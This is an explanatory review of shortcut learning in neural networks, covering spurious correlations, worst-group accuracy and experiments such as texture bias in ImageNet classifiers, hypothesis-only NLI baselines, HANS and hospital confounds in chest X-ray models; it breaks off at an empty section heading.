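# Shortcut learning in deep networks and the benchmarks that test for it

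## What is shortcut learning, and how is it measured?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained models, especially deep neural networks, to solve a task using a rule, called a shortcut, that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. A neural network computes its answer through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the numerical weights between them until the answers match the labels of the training examples. If most of the cows in those examples stand on grass, a network can score well by answering "cow" whenever it detects grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Researchers usually judge a network by its accuracy on test images that resemble the training images, and a network that relies on grass can achieve high accuracy on them.

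Other names for shortcut learning include spurious correlation, confounding and Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the last name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on the questioners' facial expressions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) repeats an anecdote about rats that seemed to distinguish a maze's colours by sight but were smelling the paint. Students take shortcuts too when they learn a chapter by rote and do well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject, which educational researchers call surface learning.

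### Four kinds of decision rule

Every trained network implements a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers. Geirhos and colleagues classify these rules by which tests they pass. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source and mixture as the training data; in practice, researchers shuffle one dataset and hold part of it back for testing. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source or mixture. The examples below come from a toy task of telling drawn stars from drawn moons.

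| Kind of rule | Fits the training data | Passes an ID test | Passes OOD tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | no | no | no | answer "star" whenever the image has a white pixel |
| Overfitting rule | yes | no | no | look the image up in a memorised list |
| Shortcut | yes | yes | no | go by the location of the object |
| Intended rule | yes | yes | yes | go by the shape of the object |

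Geirhos and colleagues ran this task as an experiment. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so location identified the category only when height and side were combined. The network was small, with three fully connected layers, so it had a separate weight for every pixel position. It easily sorted new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between location and category, accuracy fell to random guessing. The network had learned location and ignored shape, which the ID test had not revealed.

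A rule of counting white pixels also fits these data, because the moons are smaller than the stars. A network that counted pixels would have passed the test with changed locations, and only a test with random sizes would have revealed the shortcut. An OOD test therefore reveals only shortcuts that rely on a cue it varies, so passing one such test is weak evidence that the network learned the intended rule.

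*Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay in The Gradient by members of the same team, stresses that location, which the network preferred, was as valid a solution as shape under the training set-up. Nothing in the images indicated that the designers wanted the network to use shape. The architecture could have enforced part of that intention, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, would by design have been unable to use this shortcut.

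### Why ID tests cannot separate rules that agree

A larger test set would not have fixed the ID test's failure here. If two rules give the same answer on every input that the ID source can produce, they also give the same answers on any ID test, because the test is a sample of those inputs. They therefore get the same accuracy, and the same score on any other measure that depends only on the answers. Their answers can differ only on inputs that the ID source never produces.

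*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on all training inputs and has a shorter description. In one example, the task is to decide whether a string consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training data are all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts just those two strings makes no mistakes in training but rejects every longer correct string.

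A larger experiment shows that models with equal scores can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules always agreed on the training data. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses; the other also requires them to nest properly. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on ID data. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, such as "())(", which has equal counts but does not nest. One cluster of models rejected almost none of these strings, consistent with the counting rule, while another rejected most, consistent with the nesting rule. A small third cluster answered by the first symbol alone. That rule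 does not fit the training data, and these models applied it only to unfamiliar strings. A network can therefore follow different rules on different inputs, and the four-way taxonomy is a simplification in that respect.

Li and colleagues also found a partial way around the limit. They could often predict which rule a model would follow on the unfamiliar strings from its attention patterns on ID data, which show the parts of the string it weighted most. The logical argument covers only tests of a model's answers, so it does not rule out predicting the rule from the model's inner workings.

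*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this situation underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and varied only choices that leave ID accuracy unchanged, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The resulting models behaved differently on tests outside the ID data. They distinguish this from a second situation, in which the unwanted cue carries information that the intended features lack, so the most accurate rule on the training distribution has to use the cue and the intended rule has lower ID accuracy.

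### What makes a correlation spurious

Machine-learning researchers seldom use "spurious correlation" in the statistical sense of a correlation between two variables where neither causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and recorded the reasons given in each for objecting to a correlation. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causality. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), harmful (80), or unlike what a human would use (53). Some papers could be counted more than once. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, likewise find no agreed formal definition. They list three in use: a feature that fails under a change of distribution, a feature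 with no causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt.

A correlation can be spurious under one of these definitions but not another. Tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon drives both. This correlation is spurious under the causal definition, but Bell and Wang point out that someone might predict tides fairly well from moonlight.

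Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. In a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds where most of the waterbirds have water behind them, the background is spurious if the task is to name the kind of bird by its features. *Navigating Shortcuts* observes that if the task is to classify by habitat, the background becomes the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one, even though the pixels and correlations are the same. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, like that between waterbirds and water, from those introduced by data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Even a perfectly representative sample would contain the first kind.

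Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the model's purpose. Here, a spurious attribute is a property of the input, such as the background, that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. The intended feature is the property that the designers want the model to use. Anyone who designs an OOD test therefore has to decide which changes a model should handle. Bell and Wang note that no rule can handle every change, because any given correlation breaks in some possible distributions. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good OOD test should have a clear shift, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for most current models. The third criterion is sensible for driving research, but it also makes such tests over-represent the conditions under which models fail.

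### Domains, groups and two kinds of shift

The standard way to train a network is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), called plain training from here on. It chooses the weights θ that give the lowest average error on the pooled training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σᵢ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and n is the number of examples. The formula weights every example equally and has no term for the example's source.

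Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that pooling and shuffling training data from different places discards useful evidence. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pastures, and 90% of those from another do, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass varies by place, while cows look alike in both countries. Shuffling the pictures together hides this difference.

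A source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera, is a domain. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, describe the training data as a mixture of domains in certain proportions and the test data as another mixture. Two problems then differ in what changes:

- In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from training. A model learns from the tissue slides of some hospitals and faces slides from another. The usual score is average accuracy on the new domains.
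- In subpopulation shift, every test domain was present in training, but the proportions change. The usual score is accuracy on the domain where the model does worst.

The boundary can blur, for instance when a test domain does appear in training but only very rarely.

In work on shortcuts, the relevant subpopulations are usually groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute, so two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. A minority group is rare in the training data, usually because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on it.

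### Average and worst-group accuracy

With groups in place, the two main scores are easy to write down:

average accuracy = Σ over groups (share of the group × accuracy on the group)

worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy on any group

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on average accuracy however the proportions of the groups change, provided the images within each group stay of the same kind. The average is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. The bound does not apply to groups that nobody defined or to new domains.

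The scores can differ widely, as in this invented example based on the cow-and-camel thought experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues. Two rules are used to classify 1,000 images. The background rule labels an image "cow" if it shows grass and "camel" if it shows sand. The shape rule is based on the animal's shape and is right on 90% of each group.

| Group | Images | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
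| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **95%** | **90%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **0%** | **90%** |
| **Average if the groups were equal** | | **50%** | **90%** |

The background rule's average accuracy is five points higher, so choosing a model by that score would mean choosing the one that gets every cow on sand wrong. Unlike the stars and moons, these data contain exceptions to the shortcut, so an ID test can reveal the problem if someone has labelled the backgrounds and reports each group's accuracy separately. Accuracy is less precise for a small group, though. In a group of 25 images, one more mistake lowers it by four points.

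*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) gives the general form of this arithmetic for two balanced classes. The shortcut rule's error is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label, from 1 (always together) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (always opposed). In the example, ρ is 0.9, so the error is 5%. The error would rise to 50% if the groups were equal in size (ρ = 0), and to 95% if the proportions flipped so that most cows were on sand (ρ = −0.9).

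Li calls the intended feature's correlation with the label γ, which is 0.8 for the shape rule. Li proves that a simple linear classifier, under plain training with a penalty on large weights, adopts the shortcut rule when the shortcut's correlation in training exceeds γ. On test data, the background rule is less accurate than the shape rule only when fewer than 90% of the animals stand on their usual background. If the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut does not, the classifier still gives the shortcut some weight, but it makes no errors, whatever the mix of usual and unusual backgrounds.

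Li's classifier is given its two features, whereas a deep network has to extract shape and background from pixels, so the thresholds do not apply to real networks. But even in this minimal case, a correlation in the training data, a model's reliance on it, and failure at test time are separate facts that each need their own evidence.

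## What shows that networks rely on shortcuts?

Researchers test whether a trained network relies on a shortcut in four main ways. They put the shortcut and the intended feature in conflict, withhold information that the task requires, build examples on which the suspected rule gives a known wrong answer, or collect new data elsewhere. Some of these tests show only that the data contain a shortcut, while others show that a network uses it or that accuracy falls when conditions change. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2020 and mainly tested image classifiers trained on labelled photographs and early pretrained language models, so they do not establish how the language and multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 behave.

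### Putting two cues in conflict

A photograph of a cat shows both its shape and its fur, so a correct answer does not reveal which of the two a network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 images in 16 categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only source images of objects and textures that all four tested networks classified correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" for the cat could recognise both source images separately.

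Human participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose a category, under instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Counting only answers that matched the image's shape or texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The four networks, all trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, chose the shape between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet) of the time, and the texture otherwise. A substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

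The main rival explanation for these results is that the test images are unnatural. The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but they had never trained on such pictures, so unfamiliarity could explain that result without a dependence on texture. The conflict images are closer to photographs, though a cat with elephant skin is still an odd object. To test the effect of training data, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a ResNet-50 network on the result. Its share of shape answers on the conflict images was 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. This architecture can therefore classify the conflict images by shape, and its preference for texture depends on the training data. The researchers used different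 style-transfer methods for the training pictures and the conflict images, so familiarity with one method's artefacts is unlikely to explain the increase.

Further results from the same experiments fit the definition of a shortcut, since texture works well on ImageNet and poorly once the textures change. One network could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. It had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, but only 10.0% of the time when the researchers trained and tested it on repainted pictures. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on photographs and 16.4% on repainted pictures, while the version trained on repainted pictures still scored 82.6% on photographs. However, the conflict test shows only which cue a network prefers, not whether it can use the other one.

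Researchers can change a picture's background, the suspected cue, and leave the object intact. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut the objects out of ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy may have come from the objects, because the blanked-out rectangle reveals an object's size. A network trained only on cut-out objects still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

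Backgrounds predict the class of the object in a picture. To find out whether networks trained on whole pictures use them, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on two edited test sets. One places each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and the other uses a background from a random class. Both contain the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy comes from the background's class. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6–14 percentage points less accurate with random-class backgrounds, and networks trained only on pictures from the nine test classes were 13–22 points less accurate.

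This control is important because the editing itself lowered accuracy more than the misleading backgrounds did. The ImageNet-trained networks scored 91–97% on the original pictures but only 70–85% on the edited ones with matching backgrounds. Without the control, the whole drop in accuracy between original and random-background pictures would have seemed to come from the background. The paper's estimate that 35% of pictures need their background for a correct answer has the same problem. It counts pictures that a network classified correctly when whole but incorrectly once the object was cut out and placed on a random background, so it probably includes some errors caused by editing.

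For 87.5% of objects, the researchers could find at least one background that made a network name the background's class, but this is a worst case because the background could differ for each object. Single backgrounds had less effect, and the most misleading insect background made the network answer "insect" for up to 52% of non-insect objects. More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background changed.

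Changing the background barely affected a network trained on random backgrounds, but the network was less accurate on the original pictures. Backgrounds carry real information, which people use too, especially when an object is blurred. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) finds that recognition of objects in mismatched scenes declines steadily as the semantic distance between object and scene grows. Its control images show the object alone on black, white or random noise, which helps distinguish the effect of a misleading background from that of a missing one.

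### Withholding what the task needs

In natural language inference, a model reads a sentence called the premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true given the first (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). Because the label describes the relation between the two sentences, a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always guesses the most common label.

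In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset of more than half a million sentence pairs, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored 52–54%, compared with about 35% for the same guessing strategy.

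The cues came from how the datasets' creators collected the sentences. They showed a premise to paid online workers, who wrote one hypothesis for each label and seem to have developed habits to save time. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction says that she is not taking money for them, and the neutral hypothesis adds that she wants to provide for her family. Words such as "nobody" and "never" therefore point to contradiction, a stated purpose points to neutral, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment. Length is also a cue, because neutral hypotheses tend to be longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors.

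In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only network beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. It did no better than the baseline on the other four datasets, so the problem depends on the dataset and is not inherent in the task. Poliak and colleagues note that some success without the premise could reflect knowledge of the world, which they consider more legitimate than knowledge of the workers' habits.

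A partial-input test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model with the full input uses it. To check for use, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabeled. They then tested three models that take both sentences as input. The best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues in the hypothesis.

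The gap fits that conclusion, although the hard examples may also be more difficult for other reasons. Any reliance on the shortcut was only partial, however. The researchers chose the hard examples because the hypothesis-only classifier got them wrong, so a model that gave the same answers as that classifier would score 0% on them. The three full models scored 69–73%, so they must have used the premise or cues that the classifier missed.

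Replacing the online workers with language models did not remove the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on inference data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also did much better on another's than on SNLI, so language models may share writing patterns that differ from the workers'. SNLI is still in use, and its cues remain. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words that most strongly indicate contradiction to a hypothesis-only model are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

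Niven and Kao (2019) went further in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* by first withholding information and then balancing the cues. Each item in their task gives a claim and a reason, and the model chooses which of two background assumptions, called warrants, makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

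One task provides a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and the model must choose the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, reached 77% accuracy in the best of 20 runs, three points below the average for people without training in the task. When BERT was given only the warrants, its best run still reached 71%. One cue it could use was the word "not". In the 64% of items where only one warrant contained "not", that warrant was correct 61% of the time.

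Niven and Kao cancelled such cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. Any rule that uses only the warrants gets one item in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained without these copies, averaged 50% on the balanced test and reached 53% in its best run.

Difficulty alone would not explain the 50% score if BERT kept its earlier accuracy on the original items, which are still in the balanced test. BERT must then have scored well below 50% on their mirror images, whereas a task that was simply too hard would give about 50% on both. The paper gives only the combined score, so this remains an inference. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This applies to BERT after training on 1,210 examples with the cues in place, and does not show what the same network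 could learn from data without them.

### Building cases where the suspected rule fails

Errors are stronger evidence of a shortcut if researchers predicted them from the suspected rule. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models accept a hypothesis whenever its words appear in the premise. They defined three versions of this rule and built a test set, HANS, in which the rules give the wrong answer on half of the examples.

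| Rule | Accepts a hypothesis that | Example where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | repeats an unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | repeats a complete grammatical unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

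The researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates and tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The models were almost always right when the rules gave the correct answer, but most scores fell below 10% when the rules gave the wrong one, although guessing would score 50%. BERT did better than the others overall and scored about 84% on MultiNLI's own test. Yet it failed on every example in which the hypothesis swaps the subject and object of the premise, such as the premise "The judge called the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge".

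Difficulty alone would push scores towards 50%, not close to zero. McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97% while online workers averaged 76%. Workers from the same platform had scored 92% on MultiNLI examples in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people as well. But the online workers were about equally accurate on HANS where the correct answer was entailment (75%) and where it was not (77%), whereas the models made almost all of their errors where it was not.

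HANS alone does not show whether a model relies on word overlap or answers "entailment" to any unusual template sentence, because every hypothesis in it consists of words from the premise. A test that varies the overlap can address this. McCoy and colleagues cite one by Naik and colleagues (2018), who added "and true is true" to ordinary hypotheses. This lowers the overlap without changing the correct answer, and Naik and colleagues also found evidence of the overlap rule.

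McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, three of the four models did very well on HANS. The fourth ignores word order, so it cannot solve some of the cases. The other three architectures' earlier failure on HANS therefore did not mean that they were unable to make the distinctions it tests.

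The retrained models may not have learned the intended rule. In a further experiment, the researchers withheld some types of example from the added data, including valid inferences from passive sentences. BERT then got all inferences of that type wrong. The added data still included many invalid inferences from passive sentences, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to reject any inference from a passive premise.

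### Moving to a new site

Tests with conflicting cues, tests with partial inputs, and HANS all require researchers to guess the shortcut in advance. Testing at a new site does not, because researchers only need to collect data there and see whether accuracy holds. But many things change at once between sites, so researchers cannot tell from a fall in accuracy alone what caused it.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrate the problem with three photographs of cows. A commercial recognition service identified the cow on a pasture but did not label either of the two beach scenes "cow". The paper's measurements come from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A network trained on pictures from ten camera sites misclassified 19% of the test pictures from those sites and 41% from nine other sites.

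Background is a likely cause of the gap because each camera is fixed and its background hardly changes. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% at the familiar sites and 20% at the new ones. This shrank the gap from 22 points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites. If background were the only cause, cropping should have nearly closed the gap. Beery and colleagues think the mix of species is an unlikely explanation because it was similar in the two test sets. Differences in lighting, camera type and viewpoint, and the background left inside each crop, could all contribute.

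Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) identified the cause more precisely in a study of chest X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 scans from three American hospital systems and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on pooled scans from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those two systems, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

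The pooled data contained a strong shortcut. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. A rule that ignored the images and scored each scan by its hospital's pneumonia rate would have had an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital system from the images for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the network did not depend on it. In a sample of NIH scans, most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

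To test whether networks use this shortcut, Zech and colleagues selected new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how many of the cases came from each system.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
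| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score at the training hospitals rose and its score in Indiana fell. Because the researchers manipulated the link between hospital and disease, this is much stronger evidence of reliance on a shortcut than the drop in the natural data. The fall is less certain than the rise, because Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia and its scores have wide, overlapping confidence intervals.

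The study's figures do not support the claim in Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 review of shortcut learning that the pneumonia network made reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia at all. Recognizing the hospital system cannot help a network rank patients within that system, yet the pooled network still had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It also did better in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or NIH alone (0.725), although these differences too rest on 39 cases. Its AUC probably fell from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana more because the pooled score was inflated than because the network read the Indiana scans poorly.

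Some of the accuracy within a hospital may come from other shortcuts. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency-department scans from its ward scans without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's scans were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Differences in labelling add another complication, because Mount Sinai counted a scan as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

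Performance can also drop on new data from the same site. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, from which its training data came, and 0.67 on the second, which covered a later and longer period.

### COVID-19 and the limits of external tests

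DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined systems that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. They used explanation techniques, which estimate how each part of an image contributes to the answer, and found that the systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The systems failed when the researchers tested them in new hospitals. They blame the way developers had obtained the training data, which they say created a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts.

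Explanation techniques can reveal shortcuts that nobody had suspected. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe networks that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and others that predicted cancer from the staining patterns of a particular laboratory or scanner. But according to Zech and colleagues, the available methods for finding out what drives a network's predictions are inexact. A heatmap that suggests a shortcut is therefore best followed by an experiment that changes the suspected cue.

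DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a system in new hospitals is also not enough to ensure that it relies on medically relevant signs. Zech and colleagues give an example of a shortcut that such tests could miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many of the NIH scans with this diagnosis show one. A network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital, yet miss patients in an emergency department who have not received a tube and still need a diagnosis.

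Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before using it to build a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect particular cues, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate the scans with COVID-19 from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. As with the hypothesis-only tests, a positive result shows that a shortcut is available, and a negative result applies only to the cues that the detectors can recognise.

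The problem has continued since the pandemic. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic had found a lack of clinically viable X-ray models. It lists patient positioning and text on the image among the shortcut cues, and notes that adding data does not necessarily help. Delzer and Bender tested methods for correcting shortcuts under conditions they consider typical of medicine, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation. The validation sets contained too few minority-group examples to be a reliable basis for choosing between models.

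### Hidden subgroups

Hospitals usually know where they took a scan, so researchers can compare sites, but other important groups have no label. A single disease label can cover several subtypes, and a model may score well on the disease as a whole while failing on a rare but serious subtype. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk in medical imaging. Delzer and Bender include work on hidden subgroups by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) among their medical examples of Clever Hans behaviour.

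If a dataset records which patients have a collapsed lung but not which have a chest tube, those without a tube are an unlabelled minority group, and nobody can calculate the model's accuracy for them. Worst-group accuracy over the recorded groups, such as age and sex, could be high even if the model missed most of these patients. The relevant groups can also change over time. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that new variants, vaccination and changes in treatment altered which groups mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic.

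Even when the groups are known, a difference in accuracy between them does not show that a network relies on a shortcut. Gourabathina and colleagues trained small networks on patient records with plain training. On intensive care records, where certain combinations of race and gender were rare, average accuracy was 80.0% and worst-group accuracy was 72.1%. On an international registry of heart patients, where some age and gender groups were rare, the figures were 95.1% and 93.3%. A group can have lower accuracy because the network saw few examples of it, because its cases are harder to predict, or because its labels contain more errors. Researchers would have to change the suspected cue and keep the rest of the data the same to attribute the difference to a shortcut, as Zech and colleagues did when they varied the pneumonia rates of two hospitals.

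## Why do networks learn the shortcut first?

In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, recognising the hospital improved a network's predictions on data from the same sources. Many other shortcuts offer no such gain. An animal's shape is enough to identify a cow on any background, so a network could in principle classify every training picture correctly by shape alone. Networks use the background anyway, largely because of how they learn. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from small random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Many rules may fit the training data, but this procedure reaches some much sooner than others.

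### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. Researchers often cite this tendency, called simplicity bias, to explain why large networks overfit less than their size would suggest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) investigated its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. One threshold is enough if all positive examples have high values of the feature and all negative ones have low values, but four are needed if the classes alternate in five bands.

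Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 complex, five-band features, any one of which was enough for perfect accuracy. To test which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features together did not affect it. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones, which shows that they were able to learn them.

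In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images by the digit alone, although one, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

Networks can prefer a simple feature even when complex ones are more accurate. In another experiment, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while any one of the complex features allowed 100%. Small networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on in-distribution test data. An extensive search over training settings did not help.

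Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. When the data has one simple feature, one three-band feature and many noise inputs, gradient descent puts large weights on the simple feature and barely changes the weights on the three-band feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real shortcuts are simple in this sense, and they only conjecture that their results hold beyond their datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies used partly artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature.

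### Easy to extract or good at predicting

A cue can also be easy to use because it is large or strong. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two features and controlled both properties separately, making the shortcut more available mainly by multiplying it by a larger factor. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier. This comparison matters because neither feature predicted the label perfectly, so even the optimal classifier could make some use of the shortcut.

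In one experiment, the intended feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and a shortcut did so 85% of the time. Networks relied too much on the shortcut if it was 64 times larger. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones. In a version with images, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. An image network relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even if its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason why networks use them.

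Hermann and colleagues also derived how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer, using several approximations. If the units are linear, availability makes no difference. If they are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

availability factor × distance between the class averages

The distance between the averages increases with predictivity, so a large enough availability factor can compensate for poorer prediction.

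### The shortcut in a linear example

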